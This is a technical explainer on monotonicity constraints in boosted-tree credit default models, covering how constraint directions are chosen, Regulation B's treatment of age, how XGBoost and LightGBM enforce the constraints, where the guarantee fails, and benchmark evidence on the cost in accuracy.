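Some inputs have a clear direction over most of their range but not all of it. Risk generally rises with card utilization, and Koklev imposes an increasing constraint on utilization in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. But people who don't use their cards may be riskier than light users, for instance because they have no recent record of repaying. Suppose 3 percent of non-users default and 1.5 percent of light users do. An increasing constraint forces the model to predict a risk for non-users no higher than for light users, so it will underestimate the risk of non-users, overestimate that of light users, or both.

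The lender can add a yes-or-no input for "card unused", leave it unconstrained, and keep the constraint on utilization. The model can then learn the higher risk at zero utilization. But an applicant who starts using a card changes both inputs, and their predicted risk may fall. The model is monotone in utilization with the other input held fixed, so the lender should not describe it as monotone in card use.

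The direction for loan size is ambiguous for a different reason. Larger instalments are harder to pay, which suggests an increasing constraint. But loan officers approve large loans mainly for applicants they consider safe, and the training data contain only approved loans. Koklev imposes an increasing constraint on the loan amount in the German data but leaves it unconstrained for Lending Club. Both choices are defensible, though a validator would want to know why they differ.

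### Inputs that share a raw figure

"All else fixed" is harder to interpret when two inputs depend on the same figure. In the Lending Club model, income can't rise while the debt-to-income ratio stays the same unless debt rises too. Here the two constraints happen to move the prediction in the same direction. If an applicant gets a raise and their debts stay the same, income rises and the ratio falls, and both changes can only lower the predicted risk or leave it unchanged.

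Give Me Some Credit has separate counts of how often a borrower was 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and 90 or more days late, and the first two exclude anything worse. Koklev constrains the predicted risk to be increasing in all three. When a payment that is 45 days late becomes 75 days late, the first count falls by one and the second rises by one. The constraints don't determine which change affects the predicted risk more, so a model can satisfy all three and still predict a lower risk after the payment becomes more overdue.

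Recoding the inputs solves this. They can instead be the number of times a borrower was at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. When a payment goes from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late, the first count then stays the same and the second rises, so the predicted risk can't fall if the constraints on all three counts are increasing.

The Polish data have many such overlaps. Total liabilities divided by total assets has an increasing constraint, and its reciprocal, total assets divided by total liabilities, has a decreasing one, which is harmless duplication. But if a company's assets grow while its earnings and debts stay the same, the logarithm of total assets rises, which can only lower the predicted risk, while earnings relative to assets fall, which can only raise it. So the 41 constraints don't determine whether growing assets raise or lower the predicted risk.

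A ratio can also change meaning when its denominator turns negative. A company with long-term liabilities of 50 and equity of 10 has a ratio of 5. If losses reduce its equity to −10, the ratio becomes −5. Koklev's increasing constraint then treats the insolvent company as if it had less debt than a company with none, though other inputs, such as equity relative to total assets, may offset this.

Automatic feature engineering can create such overlaps without the analyst noticing. DataRobot does not support constraints in boosted-tree models that search for differences and ratios between inputs, because these steps tend to change the direction of the relationship between an input and the prediction.

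### Age under Regulation B

American law restricts the direction for one input, age. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a lender to use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older) does not receive "a negative factor or value". The Federal Reserve Board's version of Regulation B, which parallels the CFPB's, defines a negative value as one that is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants, or less favourable than the value for the younger age group that the lender favours most.

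A decreasing constraint on age over its whole range meets the requirement for comparison with younger applicants. If z stands for all other inputs, then f(70, z) ≤ f(b, z) for every age b below 62, including the most favoured one. An increasing constraint would meet the requirement only if age had no effect.

The constraint does not ensure that the value given to older applicants matches the lender's experience. Suppose 3 percent of borrowers in their late fifties default but 2 percent of those aged 62 and over do. A weakly decreasing model may put both groups in the same leaf and predict 2.5 percent for each. The model then treats the older borrowers no worse than the younger ones, but a regulator could argue that it rates them less favourably than the lender's records warrant. To rule this out, the lender has to compare predictions with outcomes for applicants aged 62 and over.

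Koklev advises leaving age unconstrained unless there is good evidence for a direction, since its effect is often U-shaped. An American lender can't safely follow that advice, because an unconstrained model might predict higher risk in old age. The lender can instead constrain predicted risk to decrease with age, or drop age from the model. If risk is lowest at 50 and rises afterwards, the decreasing constraint makes some middle-aged applicants look riskier than they are. The law would allow a model that leaves age unconstrained below 62, as long as older applicants do at least as well as the best younger group, but an ordinary constraint applies to the whole range of an input.

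A lender that trains separate models by age needs a further check. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a system with one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else does not count as scoring age. If elderly applicants have a scorecard for a narrower age range, the system does count as scoring age, and the lender must ensure that it does not disadvantage them as a class. A constraint inside each model can't ensure this, because it doesn't limit how one model's scores differ from another's.

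Regulation B also bars lenders from considering sex and requires them to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. Hall's constraint on sex and Koklev's on marital status would therefore not belong in an American lending model, whatever their direction.

### Experts, correlations and tests

Koklev and Hall chose constraints from the same 23 inputs in Taiwanese data. Koklev constrained nine, mainly on economic grounds, while Hall constrained all 23 by the sign of each input's correlation with default. Of the nine inputs both constrained, they chose the same direction for seven (education and the six repayment records) and opposite directions for the credit limit and marital status.

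Experts can use knowledge that the data lack, and can consider an input with the others held fixed. But they can easily find a plausible reason for either direction. For example, long residence at one address may indicate that a borrower is stable, or that they can't afford to move. Experts can also reason well about the wrong quantity, as with the credit limit.

Correlation is quick to compute and leaves no room for such stories. But it measures the direction of an input alone, and its sign may be noise. With 30,000 customers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.006, and Hall's value for the oldest bill is −0.005, so a different sample could easily have reversed that constraint. Hall also computed the correlations before splitting off the test data. For age, the correlation of +0.014 led to an increasing constraint, the direction that Regulation B rules out. According to its documentation,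 *Monotonicity Constraints*, the modelling product Driverless AI can leave an input unconstrained, depending on the level of correlation. This avoids the noisiest cases, but the correlation still measures each input's direction alone.

A statistical test examines the whole pattern instead of its average slope. Koklev suggests using tests to make the choice less subjective. One of them, by the economists Patton and Timmermann, is available in the R package *monotonicity* on R-universe. It finds an increasing pattern only if even the smallest step between neighbouring groups is convincingly positive.

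Suppose the default rates in four bands of an input are 2.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 5.0 percent. With 2,000 borrowers in each band, the dip of 0.2 points is less than half a standard error, so it is no evidence against a rising pattern. The Patton–Timmermann test would not confirm a rising pattern either, since it requires evidence of a rise at every step. With 200,000 borrowers per band, the same dip is four standard errors, and a test with monotonicity as its null hypothesis would reject a rising pattern. The dip is no more important economically, so someone still has to judge whether 0.2 points matter. Like a correlation, a test on raw default rates ignores other differences between borrowers unless the analyst runs it within groups of similar borrowers.

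The most reliable approach is to choose a direction by economic reasoning and set the constraint only if the training data are consistent with that direction when correlated inputs are held fixed. If they are not, the analyst should first check how the input is coded and then leave it unconstrained.

The record should let a validator repeat the decision. In the made-up credit card example, it would list the direction as decreasing, the reason as previous vetting by other lenders, and the evidence as 4 against 3 percent at low debt and 12 against 10 percent at high debt. It would also state that the direction holds only while card debt is an input. Unconstrained inputs need an entry too, because a validator can't otherwise tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

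## How training enforces the constraint

Once the lender has chosen a direction for each constrained input, the boosting program has to enforce it in every tree. XGBoost rejects a split on a constrained input if the values on the two sides would be in the wrong order. If it accepts the split, it sets a limit halfway between the two values and prevents all later leaves on either side from crossing it. These rules guarantee that the finished model is monotone in the constrained inputs for every possible applicant, provided that nothing changes the leaf values afterwards.

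All three appear in *split_evaluator.h*, a source file in XGBoost 3.0.4. It reimplements the library's tree evaluator for graphics cards and other accelerators programmed through the SYCL standard.

### Leaf values and split gains

Before it adds a tree, the program computes two numbers for each borrower in the training data. If p is the borrower's current PD and y is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the gradient is p − y and the hessian is p(1 − p). The gradient gives the direction and size of the error, and the hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes with the log-odds. Let G and H be the sums of these numbers over all borrowers in a leaf. If the leaf adds w to each borrower's log-odds, the penalized training loss changes by approximately

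Gw + ½(H + λ)w²

where λ is a penalty on large leaf values. This is smallest at

w* = −G/(H + λ).

The code can adjust this value. A second penalty, α, can move G towards zero before the division, a leaf whose H is too small gets the value 0, and the user can cap the size of w.

To compare possible splits, XGBoost gives each leaf the score

S(w) = −(2Gw + (H + λ)w²)

which is the change in loss multiplied by −2. At w* it equals G²/(H + λ). The gain of a split is the sum of the two children's scores minus the parent's score. In the full criterion, which the Rust library irithyll-core restates and credits to Chen and Guestrin, one halves this difference and subtracts a minimum gain, γ. The program normally takes the split with the largest gain.

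Suppose the training data contain 960 borrowers, the model starts by giving everyone a PD of 50 percent, and λ, α and γ are zero. Each borrower then has a hessian of 0.25. The first split is on debt:

| | Borrowers | Defaults | G | H | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 480 | 192 | 48 | 120 | −0.4 |
| High debt | 480 | 264 | −24 | 120 | +0.2 |

The children score 48²/120 = 19.2 and 24²/120 = 4.8. The parent has G = 24 and H = 240, so it scores 2.4, and the gain is 21.6.

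### Order, midpoint and clipping

Under an increasing constraint on debt, the program checks that the low-debt value is no greater than the high-debt value. Here −0.4 ≤ +0.2, so the split is allowed. If the values were reversed, the program would set the split's gain to minus infinity, so it could never be chosen.

This check alone does not make the tree monotone. Suppose the low-debt side next splits on income, which has no constraint. The 280 borrowers with higher incomes had 77 defaults, which gives a leaf value of −0.9, and the 200 with lower incomes had 115, which gives +0.3. Neither split breaks the order rule. But a lower-income applicant with low debt now gets +0.3, while the same applicant with high debt gets +0.2, so more debt reduces the predicted risk.

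The midpoint prevents this. When the program splits on debt, it computes

m = (−0.4 + 0.2)/2 = −0.1

and makes m the upper bound for everything on the low-debt side and the lower bound for everything on the high-debt side. A later split on an unconstrained input passes these bounds to both of its children unchanged. If a leaf has lower bound L and upper bound U, the program replaces a best value below L with L and a best value above U with U. This is called clipping. In the example it reduces +0.3 to −0.1 and leaves −0.9 as it is. An applicant with a lower income now goes from −0.1 to +0.2 as debt rises.

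The same rules would have prevented the dip in the made-up three-tree model. Tree 3 adds +0.10 for debt ratios up to 45 percent, so every leaf above 45 percent would need a value of at least +0.10, which would rule out the leaf with −0.35.

XGBoost clips the values before computing the gain, so the loss of fit affects which split it chooses. In the example, clipping changes the lower-income leaf's score from 4.5 to −3.5 and reduces the gain of the income split from 42.0 to 34.0. A negative score means the leaf fits its borrowers worse than a value of zero would. The split is still worthwhile because the other leaf fits so well.

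XGBoost's histogram method sorts each input's values into bins and considers only the thresholds between bins as candidate splits. XGBoost's documentation warns that monotonicity constraints may rule out all of these candidates, which leaves the tree unnecessarily shallow, and suggests allowing more bins.

Version 3.4.0 added a different treatment for trees whose leaves contain several values, one for each outcome that the model predicts. If the two children are in the wrong order for one outcome, XGBoost gives both of them a common value for it. With α at zero, this value is

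w = −(G_left + G_right)/(H_left + H_right + 2λ)

clipped to the bounds from higher up the tree. The penalty appears twice because there are still two leaves. Isotonic regression pools neighbouring groups in the same way, and pooling lets the tree keep a split that is useful for the other outcomes.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on the bounds never widening on the way down a tree. The program clips both children's values to the bounds of the node it is splitting, so the midpoint of those values also lies within the bounds. Replacing one of the bounds with the midpoint therefore narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

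Suppose a tree with an increasing constraint on debt scores two applicants, x and x′, who are identical except that x′ has more debt. Only a split on debt can separate them, and if one does, x goes to the low-debt side and x′ to the high-debt side. Otherwise, they reach the same leaf and get the same value.

If a split does separate them, let m be its midpoint. When the program made the split, the order check ensured that the low-debt value was at most m and the high-debt value at least m. If either side has split again since then, clipping has kept all its leaves on the correct side of m. Writing f for the tree's output, we have

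f(x) ≤ m ≤ f(x′).

For a decreasing constraint, the upper and lower bounds change places. If several inputs have constraints, the same argument applies to each one separately.

The boosted model adds the outputs of these trees to a starting value, usually after multiplying them by a small positive learning rate η. Each tree's contribution is at least as large for x′ as for x, so the total F is too. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−F)) then converts F into a PD without changing the order. A later recalibration also preserves the order if it applies one increasing function to all applicants, but separate recalibrations for low-debt and high-debt applicants might not.

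The proof does not depend on the training data, so the guarantee holds even if the model fits badly. Some other methods instead add a penalty for violations to the training loss. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* that such a penalty does not guarantee full monotonicity.

The guarantee applies to the whole sum and may not hold for the separate parts of the model. Hu and colleagues at Wells Fargo trained a monotone XGBoost model on simulated data, then separated it into a curve for each input and a surface for each interacting pair. The full model was monotone, but some of the curves had small dips caused by the numerical approximation used to separate them. The pair surfaces rose in some places and fell in others. A dip in such a chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty.

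### Monotone trees that the bounds exclude

The midpoint rule guarantees monotonicity but is stricter than necessary. To see the effect, suppose the high-debt side of the example also splits on income. Of its 200 borrowers with higher incomes, 75 defaulted, which gives a best value of −0.5. Of the 280 with lower incomes, 189 defaulted, which gives +0.7.

This tree is monotone when every leaf has its best value. As debt rises, the value goes from −0.9 to −0.5 for higher incomes and from +0.3 to +0.7 for lower incomes. The midpoint rule still excludes the tree, because the rule requires every low-debt leaf to have a lower value than every high-debt leaf, even when their incomes differ. Monotonicity doesn't require any order between a low-debt applicant with a lower income and a high-debt applicant with a higher income.

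LightGBM can set the bounds in three ways. The default *basic* method uses the midpoint. According to LightGBM's documentation, this does not slow training but over-constrains the predictions. The *intermediate* and *advanced* methods come from Auguste and colleagues. The table shows how all three treat the example, assuming the low-debt side splits first and a leaf keeps its value until it splits again.

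| | Default rate | Best value | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, higher income | 27.5% | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Low debt, lower income | 57.5% | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| High debt, higher income | 37.5% | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| High debt, lower income | 67.5% | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Sum of leaf scores | | 108.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 107.5 |

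The intermediate method limits each side by the other side's actual value. After the split on debt, the low-debt side may go up to +0.2 and the high-debt side down to −0.4, so the lower-income leaf with low debt gets +0.2 instead of −0.1. The program must then check whether this new value conflicts with leaves elsewhere in the tree. It goes up the tree from the new split, and at each split on a constrained input it goes down the opposite branch and updates the bounds there. In the example, it raises the lower bound on the high-debt side from −0.4 to +0.2.

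That hurts the high-debt borrowers with higher incomes, whose best value is −0.5. They get +0.2, a PD of 55 percent, although only 37.5 percent of them defaulted. The total score is lower than with the basic method. The intermediate method allows a wider range of values at each step, but a leaf that uses the wider range narrows the range left for the leaves on the other side.

The advanced method avoids this by storing separate bounds for different ranges of the inputs. The high-debt side then has a lower bound of −0.9 for higher incomes and +0.2 for lower ones, so the value of −0.5 can stay. The program also recomputes bounds when a later split makes them looser, whereas the intermediate method only tightens them. This requires a lot of storage and recalculation, and Auguste and colleagues estimate that training can take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

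In Auguste and colleagues' example, the intermediate method does better than the basic one. The first split gives predictions of 0.3 and 0.6, and the upper side then splits into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. One group on the lower side has a true value of 0.7, and the constraint only requires its prediction to stay below that of the 0.8 leaf. The basic method predicts 0.45 for this group, the intermediate method 0.5 and the advanced method 0.7.

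The order of the splits also affects the leaf values. If the example tree had split on income first, the program would have compared low and high debt only within each income group, and all four leaves would have kept their best values. A program that could choose either input would have split on income first here, since that split has a gain of 96.3, against 21.6 for debt. A program that considers only a random selection of inputs at each split may still start with debt. The program chooses one split at a time and doesn't account for how a split on a constrained input will restrict the leaves below it.

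Auguste and colleagues therefore suggest making such splits less attractive near the top of the tree. Their method multiplies the gain of a split on a constrained input by a factor that depends on its depth d, with d = 0 at the root, and on a setting r:

- 0 if r ≥ d + 1
- 1 − r/2^d if r ≤ 1 and the first case does not apply
- 1 − 2^(r−1−d) otherwise.

With r = 2, the factor is 0 at the first two levels, ½ at the third and ¾ at the fourth. Adding a tiny amount to the factor allows a split on a constrained input when no other split is available. LightGBM includes this penalty but turns it off by default.

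Auguste and colleagues found a small improvement when they used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with increasing constraints on age, years of education and weekly working hours. Their best combination reduced the loss by as much as 1 percent early in training, but only about 0.1 percent when the model was at its best. They used trees at most five levels deep and expect a larger benefit with bigger ones.

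The difference is small partly because boosting can repair some of the damage. Hu and colleagues quote an earlier paper's view that XGBoost's trees are shallow and "any bias introduced by one tree can be corrected by subsequent trees". This is only partly true of monotone trees. In the basic column of the table, the step from low to high debt raises the log-odds by 0.8 in both income groups, whereas the default rates imply a rise of about 0.45. Later trees can increase the 0.8 but not reduce it, because they must also be increasing in debt.

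A low learning rate largely solves the problem. With η = 0.1, the first tree contributes only 0.08 of the rise, and later trees can supply the rest in better proportions. A lender who trains a few large trees with a high learning rate has more reason to try the advanced method.

### CatBoost

CatBoost's documentation page for a sample dataset, *monotonic2*, states the same guarantee, but descriptions of how the library achieves it differ. Koklev first writes that all three libraries restrict splits and leaf values, then attributes CatBoost's monotonicity to "model shrinkage", which adjusts the leaf values at each iteration.

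Shrinkage alone can't explain how CatBoost enforces the constraint, because multiplying predictions by a positive number doesn't change their order. According to CatBoost's documentation, shrinkage multiplies the existing model at each iteration by a coefficient greater than 0 and no greater than 1. In the constant mode, the coefficient is 1 minus the product of the shrink rate and the learning rate. Suppose the model gives +0.3 at low debt and +0.2 at high debt, which is the wrong order. A coefficient of 0.9 changes these to +0.27 and +0.18, so the value at low debt is still higher.

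According to the documentation, the default shrink rate depends on whether the user has set monotonicity constraints. But it describes shrinkage as a way of scaling the model, not of ordering the leaves, so another part of the program must order them.

CatBoost's usual trees would make this fairly easy because they are symmetric, meaning that every node at a given level uses the same input and threshold. A symmetric tree that splits once on debt and once on income has the four leaves in the table. A program could calculate all four values, then compare the two debt levels within each income group. Both pairs are in order here, so it would change nothing. If a pair were out of order, the program could pool the two values, as isotonic regression does. A symmetric tree therefore does not need midpoint bounds, but CatBoost's code may work differently. A lender that has to document the mechanism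 should check the step in the code that sets leaf values.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof does not cover blanks in the constrained input. If the example tree sends blanks to the low-debt side, then under the basic method an applicant with a lower income and high debt can reduce the tree's output from +0.7 to −0.1 by leaving the debt field empty. Another tree may send blanks to the high-debt side, so a blank need not behave like any particular amount of debt. The proof still holds if both applicants have a blank in a different input, because they still follow the same branches.

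**Changes after growth.** The proof also assumes that leaf values don't change after the program grows the tree. LightGBM can update a model on new data without changing its splits. By default, it sets each leaf to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the value fitted to the new data. For example, two neighbouring leaves might have values of −0.10 for lower debt and −0.08 for higher debt. If the values fitted to the new data are +0.30 and −0.20, the updated values are −0.06 and −0.092, and the order has reversed. The documentation does not mention clipping the new values to the old bounds. It also describes an option to recompute the leaf values of models trained with rounded gradients, again without mentioning the bounds. A lender that uses either option can't assume that the model still satisfies the constraint.

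Continued training creates a similar problem. LightGBM can load an existing model and add trees to it. If the lender trained the first model without constraints, its trees still contribute to the prediction, and the new monotone trees may not be steep enough to offset the places where the old trees move in the wrong direction.

LightGBM can fit a linear formula in each leaf of a tree instead of a single value. According to its documentation, it then enforces monotonicity constraints when choosing splits but not when fitting the formulas. A leaf could therefore contain the formula 0.5 − 0.01 × debt ratio, which would make the predicted risk fall as the debt ratio rises within that leaf.

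**More than two outcomes.** A lender may want to predict whether a borrower will repay on time, pay late or default. The usual model computes a score for each outcome, then calculates its probability by dividing e^score by the sum of e^score over all three. A participant in the XGBoost forum thread *Monotonicity constraints in the multinomial case* explains that the library constrains the score from each tree. But a higher score for default does not ensure a higher probability of default. If the scores for repayment, late payment and default are 1, 0 and 0, the probability of default is 21.2 percent. If more debt changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0.2, that probability falls to 18.3 percent, even though the score for default has risen.

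**Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, but ordinary rounding never puts a larger number below a smaller one. If the program adds up the trees in the same sequence for both applicants, the partial sums therefore stay in order, though a small difference can become a tie. A reversal is possible if parallel hardware adds the trees in a different sequence for each applicant, or if the software approximates the logistic function imperfectly. It would normally affect only the last few digits of the PD.

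The guarantee depends on which part of the program runs. *Less restrictive monotone constraints* (CharlesAuguste, 2019) proposed the new methods to LightGBM's maintainers, but at the time the methods worked only in the standard version of the tree-growing code. The versions for graphics cards would not compile. Two of the versions for parallel training compiled but were broken, which is worse for users because they might get a model and no error message. The more precise method also required users to turn off the handling of missing values and did not cover splits on categorical inputs.

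These faults were in a proposed change that had not been released. The maintainers asked for smaller changes that they could review separately, and the intermediate method entered LightGBM in March 2020 with extra tests and debugging checks. The developers also blocked its use with feature sampling, in which each tree or split considers only some of the inputs. A lender therefore has to check that its version supports the whole combination of settings, not just the constraint.

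H2O, another machine-learning platform, can check trees as it builds them, though this option is off by default. Its page *monotone_constraints* describes the check as testing whether a parent's prediction lies between those of its children. A check of this kind would miss the violation in the worked example, where the tree predicts less risk for a lower-income applicant with more debt. Before clipping, the low-debt parent's −0.4 lies between its children's −0.9 and +0.3, and the root's −0.1 lies between −0.4 and +0.2, so every parent passes. Finding the violation requires comparing leaves on opposite sides of the debt split.

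## Measuring the cost in accuracy

Monotonicity constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest of five public credit datasets. On a smaller dataset of company accounts, 41 constraints reduced the AUC by 2 to 3 percent and made the predicted probabilities much worse. Both results come from Koklev, an independent researcher. The evidence from lenders' own loans is more limited and less consistent, and it comes from companies with an interest in the result.

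### Koklev's benchmark

Koklev trained a constrained and an unconstrained model for every combination of the five datasets and three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). Both models in each pair had the same inputs, training cases and test cases. For four datasets, Koklev set aside a random 30 percent for testing. For Lending Club, the training loans date from 2007 to 2015 and the test loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to how a lender uses a model.

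Koklev also tuned the two models equally, trying 625 combinations of settings for each (256 for Lending Club) and keeping the one that did best in cross-validation on the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees with up to three levels, while the best constrained one had 500 trees with up to nine. Using the unconstrained model's settings for both could have overstated the accuracy lost to the constraints.

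The price of monotonicity is the percentage by which a measure gets worse. For the AUC it is

(AUC_unconstrained − AUC_constrained) / AUC_unconstrained × 100%

and for the Brier score

(Brier_constrained − Brier_unconstrained) / Brier_unconstrained × 100%.

A negative loss in accuracy means that the constraint improved accuracy. To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and computed the loss on each. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of these losses. Koklev tested both models on the same sample each time, so the effect of an unusually difficult sample largely cancels out.

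The table gives the range across the three libraries, except in the last column, which is for XGBoost only.

| Dataset | Test cases | AUC price | Precision–recall price | Brier price | AUC price, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 225,277 | 0 to 0.1% | −0.1 to 0.6% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% | −0.1 to 0.6% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
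| Taiwan credit cards | 9,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 1.5% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| German Credit | 300 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 0.1 to 2.5% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 3,151 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 13.6 to 16.4% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |

The German test set has only about 90 defaults, so its results are very imprecise. For XGBoost, the interval runs from a gain of 1.0 percent to a loss of 3.2 percent. Part of the loss of accuracy on the Taiwanese data may come from the doubtful direction of Koklev's constraint on the credit limit.

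The Polish results are the most worrying. Monotonicity constraints worsen AUC by 2.4 percent on average, but they worsen the precision–recall measure and the Brier score by five to seven times as much. Koklev's precision–recall measure is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of flagged companies that go bankrupt, against recall, the share of all bankruptcies that the model flags.

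The area under the precision-recall curve can fall sharply while the AUC hardly changes, because bankruptcies are rare. The Polish test set has about 148 bankrupt companies and 3,003 healthy ones. Suppose the 60 companies that one model ranks as riskiest all go bankrupt, and a second model ranks 30 healthy companies above them. The AUC falls by at most 30/3,003, or about 0.01. But to catch the same 60 bankruptcies, a lender using the second model has to flag 90 companies, so precision drops from 100 to 67 percent.

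Koklev treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match observed default rates. The score also gets worse when a model separates bankrupt from healthy companies less well, and the precision–recall results suggest that this happened here. The published figures do not show how much of the 13 percent comes from poorer calibration and how much from weaker separation.

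Expressing a loss of accuracy as a percentage of the AUC makes it look small, because a model with no predictive value still has an AUC of 0.5. A fall from 0.700 to 0.693 is a loss of 1 percent. Many lenders use the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1. For the same change in the model, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.400 to 0.386, a loss of 3.5 percent.

The benchmark gives little support to Koklev's suggestion that constraints reduce accuracy more when there are many of them relative to the sample size. The Polish data have one constraint for every 179 training cases and the German data have one for every 175, yet constraints lower AUC by an average of 2.4 percent on the Polish data and 0.3 percent on the German data. The share of constrained inputs does not explain the difference alone, since it is 64 percent for the Polish data and 60 percent for Give Me Some Credit, where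 the loss is 0.2 percent. The Polish loss may be larger because some of the financial ratios change meaning when equity turns negative, so a constraint in a single direction can be wrong for the companies closest to bankruptcy.

### What happened when the directions were wrong

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and the average worsening in Brier score rose from 3.0 to 11.0 percent. The largest loss in AUC was 21.2 percent, on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

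A model with a reversed constraint can still ignore the input, so the experiment mainly measures how much accuracy a model loses when it can't make proper use of the constrained inputs. In Give Me Some Credit, these include all three counts of late payments, so the loss is large. On the Polish data, reversing 41 directions reduces accuracy only about 1.6 times as much as the intended constraints do. The 23 unconstrained ratios probably carry much of the same information, but the comparison also suggests that the intended constraints already keep the model from using much of the information in the constrained ratios.

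Koklev takes the results as evidence that the intended directions were right. The results support the directions as a group but can't confirm each one. In the Taiwanese data, six repayment records account for most of the constraints that matter, and reversing those constraints would hurt the model even if the original direction for the credit limit had been wrong. To find such an error, an analyst has to change one constraint at a time.

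### When a constraint helps and when it hurts

Suppose the true default rates in two neighbouring groups are 4 and 5 percent. In samples of 100 borrowers from each group, the first group will have more defaults than the second about 30 percent of the time. If the observed rates are 6 and 3 percent, an unconstrained model may reproduce them and be wrong by two points for each group. A model with an increasing constraint can pool the groups at 4.5 percent, which is wrong by only half a point for each. The constraint thus reduces variance, the part of a model's error that comes from chance variation in its training sample.

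With 10,000 borrowers in each group, the order almost never reverses by chance, so the constraint rarely changes the estimates. If the true rates are 6 and 3 percent, however, the pooled estimate is off by 1.5 percentage points for each group, and more data will not reduce that error. A correct constraint should therefore improve accuracy most in small, noisy samples and make little difference in large ones. A wrong constraint should reduce accuracy at any sample size.

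Koklev's results for the two largest datasets fit this account, but the evidence of actual improvement is weak. CatBoost's AUC gain on the German data is indistinguishable from zero, and the only clear gain in the table is a 0.2 percent better Brier score for CatBoost on Lending Club. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) reports that, on simulated data in which risk truly rises with every input, the constraint lowered the AUC of a neural network that reads payment histories by less than 0.0017.

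A lender can also lose accuracy by requiring every input to have a direction, because it then has to drop the inputs that have none. Tan tested this rule on data from 458,913 American Express customers. Of 188 inputs, 87 had a usable direction. A model restricted to those 87, all constrained, scored about 0.014 below the unconstrained model's 0.783 on a measure that combines the Gini coefficient with the share of defaults among the riskiest 4 percent. This gap reflects both the constraints and the loss of the other 101 inputs. The inputs without a direction include measures of how much a customer's monthly figures fluctuate. In a smaller model, leaving such measures unconstrained raised the score by about 0.01.

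### From AUC to lending decisions

Koklev's figures do not show how many applicants would get a different decision, because they are relative changes in AUC, reported without the underlying AUCs or an approval cut-off. If the unconstrained AUC on Lending Club were 0.70, a relative drop of 0.1 percent would mean that the constrained model ranks seven fewer pairs correctly out of 10,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The lender, however, cares about applicants near its cut-off, and the AUC gives them no special weight.

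Two models with similar AUCs can also make different decisions about many applicants. Suppose both models approve 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, but the constrained model approves 300 people whom the unconstrained model refuses, and refuses 300 whom it approves. If 9 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second would default, switching to the constrained model adds 300 × (0.09 − 0.08) = 3 defaults and reverses the decision for 600 people.

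With results for individual loans, a researcher can convert a change in AUC into a change in defaulted balance. On mortgages from the financial crisis, Tan added new features to a model that was already monotone and raised its AUC by 0.015 to 0.021. At an approval rate of 80 percent, this corresponded to a difference of 10 to 27 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in defaulted balance. These figures give a sense of scale, but they measure the benefit of the added features rather than the accuracy lost to the constraint.

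*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost models trained on Lending Club data with and without constraints. The constraints pushed individual PDs towards the mean. PDs fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model did worse. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by two of the same researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, adds that some borrowers first rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes, received higher PDs.

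One study puts the loss of accuracy "in the second decimal". If this means the second decimal of the AUC, the loss is roughly ten times what Koklev found on loans from the same platform. The two studies used different inputs, and Koklev constrained only three, so both results could be right.

Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but that depends on the lender's cut-off. If the average PD is 20 percent, moving predictions towards the mean gets more people approved when the lender refuses anyone above 30 percent, and fewer when it refuses anyone above 10 percent.

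### Lenders' own data

Tan (2026) argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that when the model already in use is monotone, researchers should compare monotone models with each other rather than with an unconstrained one. A lender that would never deploy an unconstrained model mostly needs to know whether monotone boosted trees beat its scorecard.

At the software company Intuit, a monotone model separated good loans from bad better than a scorecard did. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) draws on tens of thousands of small-business loans, with inputs from about six months of each applicant's bank transactions. On a held-back quarter of the data, monotone XGBoost had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.437 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.410 for the scorecard, a 7 percent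 improvement. According to the paper, refusing the 20 percent of applications that the model ranked riskiest would reduce the share of bad loans from 8.5 to 4.9 percent. This would avoid just over half of the bad loans, although about three-quarters of the refused applicants would have repaid.

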